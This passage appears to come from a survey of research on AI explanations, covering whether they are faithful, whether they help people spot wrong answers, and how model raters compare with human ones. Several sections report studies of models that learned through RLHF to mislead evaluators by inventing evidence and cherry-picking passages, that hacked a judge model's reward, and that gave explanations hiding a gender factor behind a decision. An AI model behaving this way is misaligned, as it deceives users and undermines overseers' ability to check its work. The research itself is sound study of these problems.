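Some studies still ask people to rate faithfulness directly. In *R2IF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models for function calling, in which a model chooses a software tool and fills in its settings, such as the city for a weather forecast. Their method, also called R2IF, rewards reasoning that supports the right choice. Eight people each rated the reasoning from R2IF and three alternatives on five tasks. The last row of the table comes from an automated test of whether the reasoning helped another model choose correctly.

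| | R2IF | ToolRL, a rival method | Reward for correct calls only | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 4.83 | 3.30 | 2.73 | 3.15 |
| "Faithfulness" | 4.78 | 2.65 | 2.28 | 2.78 |
| Change in the other model's success rate (percentage points) | +5 | −18 | −12 | −20 |

R2IF's ratings for faithfulness and comprehensibility are almost identical. If each is an average of 40 ratings, their totals differ by two points out of 200. We would expect this if raters were judging how clear and fluent the reasoning was. But the other three methods scored about 0.4 to 0.65 lower for faithfulness than for comprehensibility, so the raters did distinguish between the two to some extent.

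None of the raters could see whether the model had used its reasoning to choose the tool, so they were probably judging something else that they could see. Cheng and colleagues took their rating categories from Bhambri and colleagues, whose "faithfulness" statements were about completeness and groundedness.

The automated test doesn't establish this either, because reasoning can help a second model even if the first model ignored it. But its ranking of the alternatives differs from the one based on ratings. The original model's reasoning was rated the most faithful of the three, yet it lowered the second model's success rate the most. This is a reason for caution about the ratings, but four methods are too few to show how wrong they are.

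Plausibility ratings also can't show much improvement when most explanations already sound good. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training meant to make models' explanations more consistent with what drives their answers. Three graduate students rated the explanations' plausibility from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.92 before training and 2.88 afterwards. The researchers wanted only to confirm that training hadn't made the explanations less readable.

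### Evidence for partial faithfulness

Explanations may still be a useful guide to the model. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer questions based on seven datasets and explain their answers. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee is likely to resign. To avoid unnatural inputs, the researchers mostly altered the questions by substituting real records that differed from the original in no more than two details.

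Five other language models then predicted the answers to 7,000 altered questions, with and without the explanations. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%, so the best explanations eliminated about a third of the errors. Using reasoning traces instead of explanations led to the same conclusion.

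Random variation accounts for some, but not most, of the remaining errors. The normalised gain was 35.6% out of a possible 77.8% for one version of Qwen3, and 34.9% out of a possible 91.0% for a version of Google's Gemma 3.

Mayne and colleagues also checked whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model that wrote them. They replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly:

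| Models explained | Their own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that models' own explanations did consistently better, which suggests that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. But the substitutes gave roughly 90% of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the first model's reasoning and could only give sensible reasons for the same answer. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from models weighing such cases in similar ways. Explanations can be useful for prediction for this reason, but the gain is weak evidence that they describe a particular model's process.

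Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were seriously misleading, in that they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Its explanation had not mentioned gender, and the principle it cited implied that it would continue straight in both cases.

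The other limitation is that language models made all the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions before and after reading its explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

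The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. People made 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance, although Hong and Roth describe it as an improvement. The normalised gain is 2.0/38.6, or about 5%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question a second time.

The result depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the new question included additional facts, but fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written it. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. At other times, a persuasive detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred how the model would answer a question about police officers.

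Language models gained far more than people did from the explanations in Hong and Roth's study, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On questions with two possible answers, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit that Mayne and colleagues found would carry over to human readers. The explanations in Hong and Roth's study were also older, which makes the two studies harder to compare.

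### What partial faithfulness means for a user

An explanation can give someone who uses a model repeatedly a clue to how it will treat similar cases. If a model says it rejected an application because of the applicant's income, income is worth watching in the next application. But relying on explanations alone would be a mistake. If the largest gains that Mayne and colleagues report belong to the same model, predictions based on its explanations were still wrong nearly one time in five. Hong and Roth's participants did much worse, and the explanations made them more confident.

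The user can also test the explanation by changing only the income and asking again. This works best in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer, and with the question repeated a few times in different words. If the answer changes only when the income does, that part of the explanation has some support. If the answer stays the same, income may still have been one of several sufficient reasons.

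A user who can check the argument, like the mother at the museum, may not need a faithful explanation, but someone looking for a factor that the model shouldn't have used does. That person can't rely much on an average gain. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the normalised gain was only 6%. An auditor who suspects that gender affected a decision should change the gender and see whether the decision changes, even if the explanation never mentions gender.

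## Experiments with wrong answers: persuading without informing

A persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right, while an informative one helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is nearly always right, the two can look much the same, as these invented figures show. In them, a correct judgement means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

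| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements if 90% of answers are right | Correct judgements if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 40% | 78% | 70% |

The persuasive explanation improves people's judgements by 16 percentage points when 90% of the answers are right, even though it doesn't help them identify the wrong ones. This gain disappears when half the answers are wrong. Researchers therefore choose questions that the model often gets wrong. Kim and colleagues did this and found that explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

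### False trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested people who could follow an explanation but would struggle to check the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned an extra 25 cents for every correct judgement.

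The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- R1's raw reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini
- a one-sided post-hoc explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided post-hoc explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued both for and against the answer

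Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
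| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Two other published figures provide a check on the second column: accuracy (the share of correct judgements) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted equals 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy. For the answer-only group, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533. In the order of the table, the results are about 53%, 58%, 55%, 52% and 47%, all within about a percentage point of the figures in the column.

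False trust was highest when people saw only the answer, which contradicts the paper's main claim that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations increase false trust compared with giving no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust to participants who lacked the knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. But explanations are supposed to help with this problem, and the traces seem to have done so. People who saw them accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones.

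The paper also describes traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative. This description fits the one-sided explanations best, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14. The paper credits only the two-sided explanations with helping people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. According to the table, the summaries did this too, and people with traces judged correctly as often as people with two-sided explanations (60.4%).

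These comparisons are imprecise. Each percentage in the first two columns comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The true margin is probably larger because each person contributed four of those judgements. The increases in acceptance of right answers are therefore borderline. On wrong answers, no two groups differed by more than about 11 points, so the experiment can't establish that any kind of explanation made people accept more or fewer of them. The main text calls the increase in false trust significant but reports no significance tests.

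False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If people with traces kept accepting 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, but the model was right 90% of the time, false trust would fall from 41.9% to 7.4%. At that accuracy, people with traces would make correct judgements 72% of the time and people with two-sided explanations 66%, because two-sided explanations also led people to reject more right answers. Two-sided explanations may still be preferable when accepting a mistake does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

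Participants also said how familiar each problem was. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, the group with two-sided explanations did best, judging 64.0% correctly against 47.4% for the answer-only group. On problems they had no idea how to solve, where they depended most on the explanation, participants judged 58.9% correctly with traces, 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with answers alone.

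### Helpfulness, satisfaction and noticing mistakes

After judging each answer, participants in Palod and colleagues' study said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They found the one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time, the two-sided ones 72.4%, the summaries 64.0% and the raw traces 56.5%. The highest ratings went to explanations written by a model that hadn't produced the answers.

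The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of judgements behind them:

| | Found helpful when the answer was right | Found helpful when it was wrong | Wrong answers accepted, explanation helpful | Wrong answers accepted, explanation not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% | 49 of 82 (60%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 76% | 69% | 30 of 66 (45%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
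| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% | 44 of 62 (71%) | 7 of 38 (18%) |
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% | 43 of 51 (84%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

Participants found one-sided explanations helpful almost as often for wrong answers as for right ones, so their ratings would be of little use for detecting mistakes. People who found a trace helpful accepted 84% of the wrong answers, compared with 22% for people who didn't. They also accepted more of the right answers (89% against 53%), so finding a trace helpful was associated with accepting the answer, whether or not it was right.

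The traces may have persuaded these people. But people rated the explanations after judging the answers, so those who had already accepted an answer may have rated the text supporting it more generously. With two-sided explanations, helpfulness ratings were almost unrelated to accepting wrong answers, perhaps because such a text can also help a reader reject an answer.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, used the scale by Hoffman and colleagues to measure satisfaction with explanations. Their 136 participants each judged eight answers to questions about a short text on the screen, and half of the answers were wrong. Most participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written reason. The more satisfied people were with the explanations, the fewer correct judgements they made (a correlation of −0.25). Correct judgements also correlated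 negatively with helpfulness (−0.26) and trust in the AI (−0.38).

Satisfying explanations may not have caused the mistakes. Every wrong answer came with an explanation that supported it, so anyone who noticed that several answers were wrong had good reason to be dissatisfied. Suspicion was also unusually helpful in this experiment because half the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers but also 261 of the 544 wrong ones, so nine out of ten mistakes came from accepting a wrong answer. If the model had been right more often, suspicious people would have made more mistakes by rejecting right answers, and the correlation might have shrunk or reversed. The correlation was also weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation. Still, satisfaction scores would have misled a researcher who used them to identify which participants were judging well.

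Ratings and performance can also agree. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each, and four of the suggestions were wrong. Each column of this table shows one randomly assigned group of 20 people.

| | Suggestion only | With probabilities | With an expert's explanation | With the model's explanation |
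|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a right suggestion | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer despite a wrong suggestion | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Right answers overall | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| Clarity (1 to 5) | not given | 3.74 | 3.70 | 4.40 |

The model's explanations increased appropriate reliance: people followed more of the right suggestions and corrected more of the wrong ones. The explanations also got the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, though the differences in trust were not significant. The groups were small, and the paper prints the same test statistic for the second and third rows, which is probably a copying error. But the gain in overall accuracy was large, at 24 points over the suggestion alone.

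Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In one experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's suggestion raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing a written explanation or heat map left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but raised confidence. In another experiment, people who saw written explanations found the right answer after only 16.2% of wrong suggestions. This was the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant.

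The text of an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, and readers may be able to spot a flaw from the argument alone. The puzzles require comparing a written description with a visual pattern, which is harder. This could explain why the results differed, but the written explanations also came from different models, ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles.

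### Arguments for and against

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) picked a wrong answer to each of 500 commonsense questions that was only slightly worse than the right one. They told three models to convince readers that the wrong answer was definitely correct. Crowdworkers rated how convincing the answer was before and after reading the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5.

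| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The "before" ratings differed, though they should have been nearly equal because the crowdworkers hadn't read anything by the models yet. This suggests that different crowdworkers used the scale differently, and GPT-4's increase may have been larger partly because its ratings started lower.

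The crowdworkers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although every explanation supported a wrong answer. An explanation can do this by including only the facts that support that answer. Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to look for persuasion techniques, and it found selective evidence in 67% to 79% of the explanations of commonsense questions. The researchers didn't test explanations of right answers, which may be just as selective, so the study can't show whether explanations would have made right answers more convincing by the same amount.

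*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested right answers as well as wrong ones, using one of each for 100 commonsense questions. Half the questions were about social situations and half about general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People read one or both arguments, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 ratings in total. The first row of the table comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

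| | Social, right | Social, wrong | General, right | General, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

An argument in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and lowered those of right ones by 0.26 and 0.44. For social questions, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for the obvious, so an argument that an obvious answer is plausible makes it seem doubtful. Alternatively, the new raters may have been more reluctant than the earlier ones to use the ends of the scale, which would also lower high ratings and raise low ones.

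Reading both arguments, rather than none, lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.75 and 0.65 but barely changed those of wrong answers. This seems to conflict with Palod and colleagues' results, in which people who saw two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The difference may come from what readers knew beforehand. People can answer commonsense questions without help, so an argument can easily create doubt. Palod and colleagues' participants could rarely solve the problems, and they accepted only 60% of the right answers when they saw no explanation.

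Comparing only the new ratings avoids the problem of different raters. For social questions, showing a counterargument alongside the supporting argument lowered ratings by 0.48 for right answers and 0.42 for wrong ones, so it didn't help people distinguish them. For general knowledge questions, it lowered ratings by 0.21 for right answers and 0.62 for wrong ones, which did help. Counterarguments are useful when they are more convincing against wrong answers than against right ones, but if a model can argue equally well against any answer, they only make readers more doubtful.

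### Persuasive wording and newer models

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively explanations were written. Each of their 320 participants made 20 predictions, either about whether students would pass a class or about whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

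The four groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none. The extremely persuasive style had no larger effect than the neutral one and, if anything, a smaller one. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which helps explain why accuracy didn't improve.

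The experiment doesn't show how more convincing explanations would affect accuracy, because the extreme explanations were meant to be more persuasive than the neutral ones but weren't. Their exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they could discover that confident wording meant little.

These experiments mostly used models that are now old. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, across four experiments with 6,923 people. In conversations about British policy, elite debaters shifted people's agreement with a position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

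The AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that the AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could supply. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers.

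Policy opinions are not right or wrong in the way that exam answers are, so we can't infer from this how often people would accept a newer model's mistakes. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones harder to notice if the model argues for them well.

### Ratings as a training reward

Ratings can also change the explanations a model gives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, this training rewards both.

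Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained its reward model on either people's judgements of similar arguments or votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge each program.

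| | Change in outputs that people approved | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | not given | 18.3 points higher |

Training made the outputs hardly any more correct. To compare wrong outputs fairly, Wen and colleagues used only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. They found that the trained model invented evidence, picked out convenient passages and made consistent but untrue arguments.

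Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, object that bugs made the training unrealistic. The code cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model didn't see the story at all, so making up support was a good way to earn a reward. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. Wen and colleagues defend using a reward model that doesn't see the story, saying it stands in for evaluators who don't have time to check a long text.

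The criticism weakens the case that ordinary training has this effect, or at least that the effect is so large. But human evaluators in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the critics did not repeat that part. The experiment is therefore still evidence of what can happen when the reward favours convincing arguments and can't detect false ones.

Later studies found related effects with other kinds of training. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Additional training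 raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and certain prompts raised it by as much as 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. The study concerned political opinions, and some of its models had been trained specifically to persuade.

One possible remedy is to reward a critic for finding faults. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. With no critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. When the model also played a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%,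 compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which they acknowledge may also cut useful detail. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

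*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that adding a critic improved a model judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and gave no benefit in the other two. The results suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them. The judges in both debate studies were models, and people may be less careful. Palta and colleagues' raters, who could have relied on their own common sense, scored right answers more than a point lower after reading an argument against them.

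## Language models as raters of explanations

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers have a language model score explanations instead. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that paying three people to check one explanation for a minute each costs about 60 cents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does the same check in two seconds for 1.7 cents. The saving is only worthwhile if the model's scores resemble people's, which researchers rarely test. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation, which found that fewer than 8% of studies using a model rater had checked it against human judgement.

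### Setting up the rater

Suppose a researcher wants a model to rate the groundedness of the museum explanations. Her prompt needs the notice, the question, the answer, the explanation, a definition of groundedness, a scale with each point defined, and a format for the reply. She can often reuse the instructions she would give to people. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) tried several prompts, and most models did best with a word-for-word copy of the human raters' guidelines.

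The model can reply with a number. G-Eval instead averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model gives 4 a probability of 70% and 3 a probability of 30%, the explanation scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7.

The choice of model, scale and prompt can shift the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 120 combinations of the three on sentences that people had rated for toxicity or for positive and negative feeling, which are simpler to judge than explanations. The average rating differed from people's by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, but a scale from −3 to 3 made models overrate toxicity by 0.31 points, probably because 0 looks like "neutral" instead of the midpoint. In a second test, models marked answers right or wrong, given the correct answer, and 96.5% of their verdicts were right. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of their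 errors with a short prompt and 52% with the longest. The choice of model mattered more than either the prompt or the scale, and averaging the ratings of three models reduced the deviation from people's ratings by over a third.

Researchers usually ask the model to give a reason with each score, which can reveal that it misunderstood the instructions. But the reason is also a model's explanation and has the same problems as other model explanations, so a reason that fits the score is poor evidence that the score is right. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when a model's verdict disagreed with people's, about two-thirds of its reasons still supported its verdict.

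Finally, the researcher runs the rater several times because its scores can vary. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which grades research by AI agents, ran two models four times on each submission. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of submissions and Claude Opus 5.5 for 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on some later decisions, but partly because it had failed every submission. Repeated runs measure how consistent a rater is, but checking whether its scores resemble people's requires comparing the two.

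### Same ranking, different scores

That comparison can give two different answers. Here are invented average ratings of four explanations, from 1 to 5:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Model | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

People and the model rank the explanations identically, so the rank correlation is 1, but their scores differ by 1.1 points on average. A researcher who wants the best explanation will pick D either way. If she wants to publish every explanation that scores at least 3.5, she will publish two using people's ratings and all four using the model's. Subtracting 1.1 from the model's scores doesn't solve this, because they are too close together as well as too high, and only D would then pass.

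*Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires model raters to pass two tests. 36 models passed the first, which required their scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with people's. Only 27 of them also passed the second, which required them to agree with people on the actual scores about as well as people agreed with one another, or better.

Conversely, a model's scores can be close to people's but be of little use for judging which explanation is better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that people's and a model's ratings of 170 reasoning traces differed by an average of 0.42 points on a five-point scale, and calls this difference strikingly low. But the human ratings seem to have had a variance of only about 0.3. With so little spread, a rater who gave every trace the average human score would have come roughly as close.

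*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) has a similar problem. Twelve people and three models rated 24 explanations of software bugs as pass or fail.

| | People's verdicts that were "pass" | Models' verdicts that were "pass" | Agreement between a model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
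| Suggests a useful next step | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Is brief enough | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that models are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. However, a rater that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time on the four criteria, more often than the models did on average on each one. Most of the explanations were good, so the study was a weak test of whether the models could recognise a bad one.

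### ACORN

ACORN, an earlier benchmark, has a better mix of good and bad explanations. Brassard and colleagues collected 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions, written by people or by GPT-3.5, and had five crowdworkers rate each one. They included versions with the same content but improved wording, so that good writing would be a weaker sign of a good explanation. The raters judged eight properties: which answer the explanation supports, its overall quality, its writing, its relevance, its factual accuracy, how much new information it adds, whether any of it is unnecessary, and whether it contrasts the possible answers.

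To test whether a model could stand in for a human rater, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen person with a model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. With the three larger models, including GPT-4o, agreement mostly stayed the same or rose. The models did less well at matching the majority vote of all five people. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation with that vote, 0.72. The highest correlation for any model was 0.93 for contrast and 0.84 for which answer the explanation supports, but only 0.54 for unnecessary information.

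Brassard and colleagues then tested whether a model could make up for a shortage of human raters. They added a model's vote to those of one to four of the five raters and measured how this changed the correlation with the five-person majority.

| People voting | Change from adding the best model |
|---|---|
| Four | +0.004 |
| Three | slightly negative |
| Two | +0.019 |
| One | +0.016 |

Adding a model helped slightly when there were one or two human raters, but made no real difference when there were three or more. Two people and a model reached a correlation of 0.83, while three people reached 0.89.

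This comparison favours people, because the third person's vote, unlike the model's, is one of the five that determine the majority. Comparing both with the majority of a different group would be fairer. The gain with one person is also hard to interpret, because one person and one model tie whenever they disagree, and the researchers settled ties by taking the better label. The models are old, so a current one might help more.

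### Two models and 38 people

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and a small Mistral model with 38 people as raters. A simple program had classified iris flowers into two species from their measurements. The raters saw a list of influential measurements, a set of similar flowers, or no explanation. They guessed the program's answer and then rated five statements adapted from the scale by Hoffman and colleagues.

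People and both models rated having no explanation lowest. Neither model's understandability ratings differed significantly from people's for either kind of explanation. For satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust, GPT-4o's ratings were close to people's for the list of measurements but not for the similar flowers, while Mistral's were close for the similar flowers but not for the list of measurements. Validating either model on one kind of explanation would therefore not have justified relying on it for the other.

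Wang and colleagues ran each model 38 times to match the number of people, but 38 runs of one model are more like one rater answering 38 times. GPT-4o's answers hardly varied. The statistic that compares differences between explanations with the variation among raters was above 5,000 for GPT-4o on every statement, and below 30 for people. GPT-4o's ratings therefore appeared to show a clear difference between the two kinds of explanation on all five statements, while people's ratings showed none. More runs make the estimate of GPT-4o's average rating more precise, but they don't measure how much people's opinions vary.

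The guesses also differed, in that people's accuracy depended on whether they had an explanation and GPT-4o's did not. A model that can do the task unaided is a poor substitute for people who can't when testing whether an explanation helps them.

### XAI-Arena

*XAI-ARENA* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of programs that use tables of data to predict, for example, whether a customer will leave a phone company. Most of these explanations listed influential factors or small changes that would alter the prediction, so they differ from the reasons a language model writes. The prompt told GPT-5.4 to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user, and to give a score and a reason on each of eight dimensions.

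| Dimension | Question, shortened | Average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How clear is the presentation? | 5.70 |
| Simplicity | How intuitive is it to understand? | 5.03 |
| Interpretability | How understandable is it overall? | 4.82 |
| Faithfulness | How closely does it reflect the program's real reasoning? | 4.23 |
| Task adequacy | Is there enough information to judge the prediction? | 4.09 |
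| Trust calibration | Does it help you trust the program the right amount? | 3.77 |
| Transparency | How clearly does it reveal the inner workings? | 3.03 |
| Actionability | Would it help you take the right next step? | 2.89 |

GPT-5.4's scores for clarity, simplicity and interpretability rose and fell together. These three questions about understanding are nearly identical, so each adds little to the others. Scores for faithfulness and transparency also rose and fell with each other, while actionability was more independent. GPT-5.4 gave all eight scores in a single reply, so a halo effect is possible.

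The researchers then had 48 people rate explanations of one customer's case. Four explanations and eight dimensions gave 32 pairs of average scores, and the rank correlation between people's scores and GPT-5.4's was 0.69. The scores differed by 0.87 points on average, and GPT-5.4's tended to be slightly higher.

The correlation may be high partly because scores differ between dimensions, as with the pooled ratings in the study by Kamoda and colleagues. GPT-5.4 and people may both have scored clarity above actionability, whatever the explanation. A researcher choosing between explanations needs agreement within a dimension, where the correlations range from 1 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability. With only four explanations per dimension, these correlations are weak evidence, and Fleischhauer and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

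The faithfulness scores are especially doubtful. The method that produced the explanation accounted for about 87% of their variation, and the prompt named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have been scoring each method by its reputation. The scores were almost unrelated (−0.13) to the results of a test that removes the factors an explanation lists as most important and measures how much the prediction changes. They were strongly related to how stable the explanations were when the input changed slightly, but this may be because one of the two methods tested is both more stable and better regarded.

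### A study of explanation quality without people

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations differed in the forecasting program, the information about its reasoning, the language model that wrote the explanation, and the prompt. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 assigned all the quality scores using G-Eval, with no human ratings even for how well an explanation suits lay readers.

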